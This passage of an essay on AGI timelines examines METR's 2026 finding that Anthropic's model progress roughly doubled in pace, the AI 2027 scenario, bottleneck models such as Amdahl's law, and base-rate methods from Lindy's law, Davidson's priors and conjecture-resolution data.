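Coding is the clearest success. In April 2026 METR reported that AI agents could complete some programming tasks that take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. But METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a trial from a year earlier in which software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it was speeding them up.

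AI also does much of the setup for experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them with AI help (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

There is much less evidence that AI can choose good questions. Benchmarks supply the question, so a high score shows little about this ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

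AI systems produced new constructions in mathematics in 2026, but people had posed the questions and software could check the answers. In AI research, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that researchers described "signs of life".

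AI can speed up research a good deal before it can do all the work itself. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR then got unusually good access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed some 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

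The part of the case that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. METR included models Anthropic never released. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa says most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion.

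METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI help would have added 0.8, and the pace would have reached 1.2 without it. If the pace rose only to 1.4, AI help would have added about 0.3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI mattered when it began in late 2025. One employee named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

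A change of training method could also have produced the speed-up. Epoch AI found that separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models best fitted three of its four measures of AI progress. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late, as nostalgebraist suggests, some of the speed-up would have happened without help from AI.

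In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems wise given the 2025 trial. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. So outsiders can see fairly well that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but they mostly have to rely on METR's explanation of why,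 which is what the missing-step objection is about.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company meets it if it observes or expects two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will accelerate progress even more. Anthropic would also meet the threshold if it built a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but it said on 9 November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem close to that.

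A day later, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Anthropic had a good reason not to wait for observations, because by the time benchmark scores show that research has sped up, the research has already happened. The company admits that it noticed one acceleration only afterwards. In August it had said in the public version of its risk report that the speed-up was less than twofold. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though Zinner reports that most of the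 relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

It makes sense to base a safety policy on an expectation. But the November statement is much weaker evidence about the missing step than METR's assessment, because it is itself a forecast. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Its expectation alone does little to show a sceptic why AI research will speed up.

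### *AI 2027*

The best-known attempt to write out the whole path is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose models do more and more of its research.

| Date in the scenario | Model | What changes | Pace of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | AI helps with coding and routine research | 1.5 times |
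| January 2027 | Agent-2 | The model keeps training on new data every day | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | AI codes better than the best people | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | AI does AI research better than anyone | About 50 times |

Kokotajlo's team calculated the later dates by estimating how long people alone would take to get from one stage to the next, then dividing by the speed-up from AI.

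This answers the request to be more explicit about step 2 far better than most forecasts do, because anyone can compare each row with events. But several steps depend on techniques that didn't work at scale when the scenario came out. Agent-2's daily training is a form of continual learning, which was still an open problem in December 2026. Agent-3 depends on two further advances, and OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to help make them.

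One of these advances is reasoning in internal vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of text. A reasoning model normally works through a problem by writing, and if it chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities, that token can carry only about 17 bits of information to the next step. A vector of several thousand numbers can carry over a thousand times as much. Researchers at Meta tried this in a small model in 2024. However, it makes training slow. A developer can train a model on every token of an existing passage at once, but vectors have to be computed in sequence because each depends on the one before. Kokotajlo's team said that, as far as they knew, no leading company used the technique in its best models. They guessed that it would become worthwhile by 2027.

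The other advance is iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain lets a model spend a lot of computing time on a problem, trains a new model to produce equally good answers quickly, and repeats the process. DeepMind's Go programs improved in much the same way, but the rules of Go determine who has won. In the scenario, the method also works on less clear-cut tasks because models become good enough at judging the results.

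*AI 2027* names the new ideas and gives a date for them, but doesn't show that researchers will get them to work by then. The particular techniques may not matter, since others might do the same job. But if so, the scenario is less like an engineering plan and more like Demski's argument, which relies on researchers' record of finding new methods when they need them.

Kokotajlo's team has changed its forecasts more than once. In December 2025 they published a new model that put full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than their old one, partly because they expected AI to speed up research less before then. Early in 2026 they judged that measurable progress in 2025 had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. That spring, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their estimates about a year and a half earlier.

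METR's result suggests that the December revision went too far, at least for Anthropic. A twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the original scenario, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

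### Does this only move the miracle?

A sceptic can answer that AI-run research just moves the miracle to an earlier step. If AGI needs an ability that today's systems lack, such as coming up with fruitful new concepts, then finding out how to build that ability may itself take such concepts. In that case, running 10,000 copies of a system that can't produce them might not help at all.

Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast, but only at the things they were already improving at. METR's evidence doesn't rule this out, because it mostly concerns well-specified tasks. AI might then be speeding up work on existing methods, like the horse breeding in Benson-Tilt's carriage analogy, without helping to find the missing idea.

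A designer doesn't always need to have the ability it creates, since evolution produced intelligence without being intelligent. Similarly, people who write chess programs lose to them, but they already understood chess well enough to recognise a winning position.

The better reply is that people are still doing the research too. Human researchers invented the transformer, so they have whatever ability such inventions require. A team of people and AI systems therefore has that ability even if the AI lacks it, and the AI can speed up discoveries by taking over other parts of the work. This reply seems right, and it defeats the strong claim that AI can't help find what it lacks. But the pace of research would still depend partly on people. Benson-Tilt doubted that AI would more than double the pace of the research that matters, and nothing METR published contradicts him.

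AI agents could also search without much insight, by trying thousands of variations on a training method and keeping whatever raises a score. This works if there is a test on which scores start to rise before a system fully has the missing ability. Coding has many such tests, but nobody has a comparably good one for asking better scientific questions, and a system that is poor at judging questions can't easily grade its own attempts.

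### How much sooner?

Suppose the missing idea would take ten years to find without AI, and that AI can speed up half of the work. If AI makes that half ten times faster, it takes six months instead of five years, but the other half still takes five years, for a total of 5.5 years. Even if AI did its half instantly, the search would take five years. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports that Anthropic has cited the law when discussing how progress might slow.

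| Share of the work that AI makes ten times faster | Overall speed-up | Wait instead of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 5.5 years |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 2.8 years |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 1.5 years |
| 100% | 10 times | 1 year |

In the third row, the 5% of the work that AI doesn't touch accounts for about a third of the remaining wait.

It therefore matters how much of a researcher's work AI speeds up. Kwa, who works at METR, argues that coding agents alone have made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

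The wait shrinks further if each improvement in AI speeds up the next. If the pace of research doubled every year, researchers would do what used to take one year in the first year, two years in the second and four years in the third, and they would finish the ten years' worth of work after about 3.4 years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

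All of this starts from a made-up figure of ten years. At Demski's rate of one change of method every two years, doubling the pace would cut the wait for two missing ideas from four years to two, and for ten ideas from twenty years to ten. But a faster pace is no evidence of how many ideas are missing.

### Compute for experiments

AI can't easily speed up experiments. A lab doesn't know whether a training method works until it has trained a model with it, and that takes chips, however quickly someone writes the code.

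Cotra works backwards from METR's result to show how much this matters. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress, and only the algorithms have sped up, they must now be improving three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If they used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. To allow for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments, and on the simple assumption that the two matter equally:

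rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments hasn't grown faster than before, AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by 4 to 9 (2² to 3²). Cotra thinks the figure may be nearer 10 by now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than a team of ten. Her figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. By the same formula, though, ten times the labour makes algorithms improve only about three times as fast, because experiments hold research back.

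Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that compute for experiments kept to its old path. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different thing, and a lab whose researchers suddenly have far more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

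A lab would need about 7.4 times as much labour to triple its rate of progress through labour alone. If its compute for experiments also triples, three times the labour is enough. After allowing for extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. AI may have contributed indirectly to the rest, if Anthropic bought the chips because AI had given it more to test. But a lab can't keep tripling its number of chips every few months, because factories and power stations take years to build.

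Neither formula limits the speed-up, whereas Amdahl's law does, but the difference is small at first. With ten times the labour and no extra compute, Greenblatt's formula gives a speed-up of 3.5, and Amdahl's law gives 3.6 if a fifth of the work is waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry. With a hundred times the labour, Greenblatt's formula gives 12.6 and Amdahl's law gives 4.8, which could not rise above 5 however much labour was added. A doubling at Anthropic is compatible with both, so a forecaster can't use it to decide whether to believe in the fiftyfold speed-up that *AI 2027* describes.

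*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That suggests the present pace is not close to its limit. Unfortunately, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out.

Labs can save compute by testing ideas on small models, but a small test can miss an idea that helps mainly in large ones. Much of the transformer's advantage, for example, appeared at large scale. Suppose a lab has enough compute for either 1,000 small training runs or one large run, and its AI systems propose 1,000 plausible ideas. It can test them all on small models, where the best may look ordinary, or test one at full size. Choosing that one takes judgement about which question is worth a large run, and AI had shown little sign of such judgement by December 2026.

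## Can anyone forecast the date of a discovery nobody can describe?

Even if AI halves the time it takes to find a missing idea, a forecaster still needs to estimate how long the search would have taken without it. An argument by the philosopher Karl Popper seems to rule out such an estimate. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, could predict its own future results. If we could work out today what we will discover in 2035, we would already have discovered it.

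Alasdair MacIntyre gives an example in *After Virtue* (1981). Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years, and a friend asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle. The forecaster has then already invented the wheel, so nobody can invent it later.

The argument works only against predicting what an idea will be. The forecaster could safely have said that somebody would soon find a better way to move heavy stones than dragging them, because this describes what the invention will do but not how. A patent office can likewise estimate how many applications it will get next year without knowing what is in any of them. MacIntyre left room for such predictions, since he counted statistical regularities among the predictable things in human life, according to Dallas Baptist University's study guide to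 the book, *After Virtue, 3rd edition*.

Popper warned that such regularities may not last. He argued that astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while human societies are neither. He distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can stop when the conditions behind them change. The rate at which AI researchers have come up with big ideas is a trend, so a forecaster can use it but needs to allow for it changing.

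Popper's argument doesn't support confident scepticism either, including Bouchard's odds of 1 in 1,000. If nobody can know what researchers will discover by 2032, nobody can know that they won't discover how to build AGI.

### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". This was a sensible view of the method he knew, which was to fire protons at atoms. Nearly all the protons missed, and the beam used far more energy than the few hits released.

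*The Times* reported the speech the next day. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read the report in London and went for a walk. He later said the answer came to him as he crossed Southampton Row. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those could set off two more atoms, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings the reaction would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ atoms, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

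Stuart Russell tells this story in *Human Compatible* as a warning to people who are sure that AI will fail. Szilard's idea may have taken a day, but he didn't know which element would behave this way. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium atoms split. The first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Szilard had the idea.

Controlled fusion, by contrast, has taken much longer than predicted. By 1939 Hans Bethe had explained how fusion powers the stars, and in November 1952 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb. In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 a laboratory in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had put in (2.05), but the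 lasers had taken about 300 megajoules from the grid. Nobody has yet built a fusion power station. Bhabha could have explained the missing step far better than Szilard could on 11 September 1933, but his prediction was still wrong by half a century or more.

Anyone can find an example to suit their view. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, lists several inventions that people could arguably have made many years earlier, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rather rare in technologies with enormous potential for profit.

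These stories prove little because people chose them for their endings. Suppose experts dismissed 1,000 ideas as hopeless and ten of them worked within a decade. A writer could fill a chapter with those ten, and readers couldn't tell from it whether the experts had been wrong 1% of the time or half the time. Fusion is just as unrepresentative, since people remember it for being so late. To estimate how often something happens, you have to choose the cases before you know how they turned out. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked AGI forecasters for something like this, a careful comparison with the many failed past predictions.

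### Nine more years

Scott Alexander tries to estimate how long the wait will be in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He is replying to people who say that language models can't become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore too far away to worry about. For the sake of argument, he accepts the first two claims and asks how new the paradigm has to be.

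Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning (training networks with many layers). Critics such as LeCun and Marcus mostly think the field went wrong later, with language models. So the missing idea might be about as big as the transformer, published in 2017. Nine years had passed since then, so his middle estimate is that the next idea of that size will take nine more. He puts the chance that it arrives within three years at 25%.

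He gets these figures from a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. One way to derive it is to suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between one big idea and the next. There is then a 25% chance that today falls in the last quarter of the gap. If it does, the nine years so far make up at least three quarters of the gap, so at most three years remain. In general, if T years have passed since the last comparable idea:

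chance of another within t years = t/(T + t)

With T = 9, this gives a 3/12 chance that the wait will end within three years, 9/18 within nine years and 27/36 within 27 years. The chance that it will last at least 99 years is 1 in 12.

The answer depends heavily on which event counts as the last comparable idea. Alexander's own list of landmarks gives very different results:

| Last comparable idea | Years passed by 2026 | 25% chance within | Chance within three years | Chance within ten years |
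|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 60% | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 43% | 71% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 25% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 5% | 14% |

A forecaster can't work out from the formula which row to use. Demski, who thinks the labs change their method about every two years, would presumably choose the top one. Benson-Tilt thinks AGI needs strange new ideas, so he might choose the bottom one or reject them all. They would still be disagreeing about how big the missing step is.

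Lists of landmarks also tend to have more entries from recent years. A reader in 1990 would have named several ideas from the 1980s that few people would now rank with the transformer, and some of the entries from the 2020s may also come to seem less important.

There are two reasons to think 25% is too high, even if the transformer is the right comparison. First, people are asking about the next paradigm because the last one has just succeeded, so today is more likely than a random moment to be early in the gap between paradigms. Second, the next idea as big as the transformer might not be the one AGI needs. If only half of such ideas would do, three years count as only 1.5 in the formula, and the chance of finding the right idea in that time falls to 1.5/10.5, or about 14%.

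Alexander thinks the figure is more likely to be too low. As a field matures, the remaining ideas get harder to find but more researchers join, and he says these two effects usually keep the gaps between advances about the same length. AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to help with it. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

He also doubts that the wait would delay AGI by the full length of the wait. Labs have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while the old one keeps improving. If the old one stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while labs tried the proposals they already had, and then progress would resume where it had left off. Reasoning models are a fairly good precedent, since OpenAI introduced them when its pretraining had stalled. But that is only one precedent, and his argument assumes that one of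 the proposals works.

Even if language models can't become AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is too far away to matter, because Alexander's calculation gives a 25% chance of finding the missing idea within three years, which is a lot. The calculation gives much less support to confidence in a near date, since it leaves a 75% chance that the idea takes longer.

### Seventy years of trying

A forecaster could also count from the start of AI research, which people usually date to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines somebody who went into isolation that year. Once a year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI, but nothing about what the machines can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036. His standard for AGI is high, requiring programs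 that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

He begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. You count the successes and failures so far, add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and calculate the share of successes. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, the total chance is about 20%.

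The trouble is that the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten. Nobody should start that optimistic about such an ambitious project. If instead the chance in the first year is 1/N, then after n years of failure Davidson's method gives:

chance within the next m years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. Davidson's central choice is N = 300, which gives a 16/379, or 4.2%, chance of AGI by 2036.

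To choose N, he looked at 11 major achievements of scientific and technical fields, which took a median of 75 years. That alone would suggest a chance of around 1/75, but he lowered it because he had picked successes. Technologies that transform work have been so rare that he thinks the figure should be below 1/130. He admits that all of these arguments are weak, and he considers anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable.

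A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post that explains the method, objected that AI research had no clear "first trial" and called the approach "useless". The first complaint is fair but does little to weaken the method. With Davidson's settings, a first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years, and a forecaster can argue about that number without mentioning the first year.

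Far more happens in AI in a year now than in 1960, so calendar years may be the wrong thing to count. When Davidson counted researchers' working years, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8%, and when he counted growth in the compute used for AI, it rose to 15%. He then combined the versions, with some weight on the possibility that AGI is impossible, and got about 8%. Other choices he considered plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

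Davidson's most useful result is about the long record of failure, which sceptics often cite. With N = 300, 64 years of failure reduce the chance per year only from 1/300 to 1/364. If you expected AGI to take centuries, you learn little from its absence in the first 64 years. He concludes that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought it extremely hard before research began.

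Six more years have passed, so there are now 70 failures. With N = 300, the formula gives 0.8% for the next three years and 2.6% for the next ten. Alexander's 25% is about thirty times the three-year figure. Most of the difference comes from what each method leaves out. The person in isolation has never heard of ChatGPT or the proofs of 2026, whereas Alexander assumes that existing technology plus one more idea is enough. He is also estimating when the idea will arrive, which is an easier milestone than AGI. Davidson acknowledges that his method excludes evidence about how close AGI is, and that for some people this is the most important evidence.

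### How long do conjectures stay open?

Davidson's best data came from mathematics, although he considered it the least relevant of his comparisons. The data come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for the group, describes how it collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and settled, and updated the list in 2020.

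Leaving out the conjectures that were still open would have made the typical wait look too short. The researchers included them using a standard method from medical statistics, which treats an open conjecture like a patient who is still alive when a study ends. A conjecture that has been open for 60 years counts as unsolved for those 60 years and then drops out of the calculation.

The results fit a curve in which half of the remaining conjectures are settled every 117 years. On that curve, an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year (the hazard rate), or roughly 6% over ten years, however old it is.

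Under Alexander's rule, by contrast, the longer you have waited, the longer you should expect to keep waiting. The two are compatible because his rule is for somebody who doesn't know the hazard rate, for whom a long wait is evidence that the rate is low. If you already know the rate, and it is constant, the wait so far doesn't change how much longer you should expect to wait.

Bergal warns about several biases. Wikipedia's editors may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the waits look shorter. They may also be more likely to include especially hard conjectures, which would make the waits look longer.

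If 100 notable conjectures are open at a time, a hazard rate of 1 in 170 per year means one solution about every 20 months. Solutions came faster in 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, OpenAI published a counterexample in May to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. Aaronson reported on his blog that AI-written proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP followed that autumn, within two months of each other. In 2025 Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how a problem can stay unsolved for a long time despite a million-dollar prize. Less than a year and a half later, in November 2026, Alpöge produced a proof of the generalized version with Anthropic's models, which also settled the original because it is a special case.

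Popper warned about this kind of change. The old hazard rate described how fast human mathematicians settled conjectures, and it stopped applying when AI systems began settling them too. The same could happen to the rate at which people find new ideas about AI, although METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI systems have so far helped much less with choosing research questions than with answering them.

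### More than one missing idea

These calculations assume that only one idea is missing. Hassabis has talked about one or two, and other lists are longer. Suppose each missing idea takes nine years to find on average, with a constant hazard rate of 1 in 9. The chance of finding a particular one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/9), which is 28% for three years. (Alexander's figure is a little lower partly because nine years was his median, and here it is the mean.)

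If two ideas are missing and researchers can look for both at once, the chance of having both within t years is the chance for a single idea multiplied by itself. But researchers may have to find the first idea before they can start looking for the second. For example, perhaps nobody can learn how to make a system plan over several years until there is a system that remembers what it learned last month. In that case, the chance of having both within t years is 1 − e^(−t/9)(1 + t/9).

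| Missing ideas | Within three years | Within ten years | Within twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28% | 67% | 89% |
| Two, pursued in parallel | 8% | 45% | 80% |
| Two, in sequence | 4.5% | 31% | 65% |
| Three, pursued in parallel | 2% | 30% | 71% |
| Three, in sequence | 0.5% | 10% | 38% |

If AGI needs two new ideas, one after the other, instead of just one, success within three years is about six times less likely, but success within twenty years is only about a quarter less likely. The number of missing ideas therefore matters much more for a forecast of AGI by 2029 than for a forecast of AGI by the 2040s.

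The table treats the average wait as known, which it isn't. If the first idea turns up quickly, that is some evidence that such ideas are easier to find than people thought, so the next may come quickly too. Alexander's rule can be extended to allow for this. If all the ideas arrive at the same unknown rate, the chance of finding k of them in sequence within t years is:

(t/(T + t))ᵏ

With T = 9, this gives about 6% for two ideas within three years and 28% within ten. For three ideas it gives 1.6% and 15%, compared with 0.5% and 10% in the table. Uncertainty about the rate therefore makes a rapid run of discoveries more likely, though still unlikely.

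### From the idea to AGI

A forecast of AGI also has to allow for the time between having the idea and building the system. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years later. Alexander argues that most of that time was spent scaling up, which the labs wouldn't have to repeat. If somebody found a new paradigm in 2030, any lab willing to bet on it could quickly give it an enormous amount of compute.

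That seems right about the compute, but OpenAI also needed to work out how to train a chatbot on human ratings, which Alexander counts as a separate landmark. ChatGPT was also still far from AGI by most definitions.

If turning the idea into AGI takes d years, the idea has to arrive at least d years before the forecast date, so t in Alexander's formula becomes t − d. If one idea is missing, the chance of AGI within ten years is 53% with no delay, 47% with a two-year delay, and 36% with a five-year delay. A seven-year delay, which Bouchard considers a minimum and almost certainly too short, lowers it to 25%. The effect is much larger over three years, where a two-year delay lowers the chance from 25% to 10% and a five-year delay rules out AGI unless somebody has already had the idea.

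Byrnes agrees with the sceptics that language models will never become AGI, whatever developers add to them, and he thinks the right method is still undiscovered. Yet he believes that once this method first looks relevant to AGI, getting from there to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over zero to two years. By his account, *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step.

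Byrnes has two main reasons, and one is the human brain. Its cortex looks to him like one fairly uniform learning algorithm, repeated about 100 million times. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a small genome, and the design changed little between chimpanzees and people. People later used the same brain that evolved on the savannah for farming, computing and spaceflight. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, so whoever finds it won't need a separate research project for each ability.

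His other reason is that even a mediocre language model can do a lot, because it imitates human text. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would have to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a system to do anything impressive would be most of the work. That work would still take a long time, but hardly anyone would be paying attention to it, and by the time it succeeded the system would be close to surpassing us.

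A commenter on the post gives good reasons to expect a slower path. Language models also have a simple core, which somebody could explain in about 30 pages, but developing them took many years. Developers could also make an early version of the new method useful sooner by combining it with imitation of human text, even though the brain doesn't learn that way, so the world would see weaker versions first. The commenter adds that AlphaZero probably needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to get from a skilled Go player's level to far beyond the best human.

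The point about combining methods is the strongest of these, since companies have good reason to sell a half-finished system that works. Compute is less of an obstacle, because the largest labs already own or rent many chips. If one of them had tested the new method on a few hundred, it could run it on 300 times as many without building anything.

Even Byrnes is vague about when the idea will arrive. He usually says "probably 5 to 25 years", and adds that neither he nor anyone else knows. He argues that five years could be enough because large language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. But he also thinks it could take 25, since a hard problem can stay unsolved for decades even when the answer turns out to be simple.

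He expects the decisive algorithm to stay obscure until very shortly before superintelligence, with a few enthusiasts, a few niche uses and no widespread belief that it leads to AGI. If so, the lack of a convincing candidate today is only weak evidence against AGI arriving in the next few years. Somebody may even have published the idea already, just as Google's researchers published the transformer years before most people heard of it. In that case, some of the delay has already passed, and a forecast that adds time for discovering the idea will put AGI too late.

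## How far should the objection move a forecast?

Byrnes and Bouchard agree that scaling up language models won't produce AGI. Yet Byrnes thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, while Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. So agreeing that a step is missing doesn't determine how much to lower a forecast.

Research on disasters offers a useful rule for this. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possible flaw alone then adds one in a million to the chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's figure.

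To get the overall chance, they multiply the probability of each case by the chance of catastrophe in that case, then add the results. For AGI by a given date, the two cases are that current methods are enough and that somebody has to make a breakthrough first:

chance of AGI = (chance that current methods are enough × chance of AGI if they are) + (chance that they aren't × chance of AGI if they aren't)

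Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if current methods are enough and a 20% chance if they aren't. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should forecast 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. If the missing-step objection persuades them that current methods have only a 10% chance of being enough, their forecast becomes 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%. They have gone from undecided to almost sure that the sceptics are right about current methods, but their forecast has fallen by less than half.

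The result is very different if AGI has only a 2% chance of arriving by that date when it needs a breakthrough.

| Chance that current methods are enough | Forecast, if AGI is 20% likely when it needs a breakthrough | Forecast, if AGI is 2% likely when it needs a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 54% |
| 50% | 40% | 31% |
| 10% | 24% | 8% |
| 0% | 20% | 2% |

Whether the chance of finding and developing a new idea in time is 20% or 2% hardly affects the forecast of someone who trusts current methods, but it almost entirely determines the forecast of someone who accepts the objection. If the chance is 20%, no argument about the limits of language models can bring the forecast below 20%. A sceptic who wants a much lower forecast has to argue that people won't find and develop a new idea in time, but most sceptics spend far more effort on what is wrong with language models.

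The objection weakens a forecast of AGI by 2029 much more than a forecast of AGI by 2036. If two ideas are missing and it takes two years to turn the second into AGI, Alexander's rule for the arrival of new ideas gives about a 1% chance of AGI within three years and a 22% chance within ten.

A low chance of a breakthrough is not enough to justify Bouchard's figure. Even if a breakthrough by 2032 were impossible, the chance that current methods are enough would have to be below 1 in 600, assuming a 60% chance of AGI if they are. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and they treat retractions as a lower bound on serious mistakes. It is hard to see why an argument about the future of AI should be more reliable than a biomedical paper.

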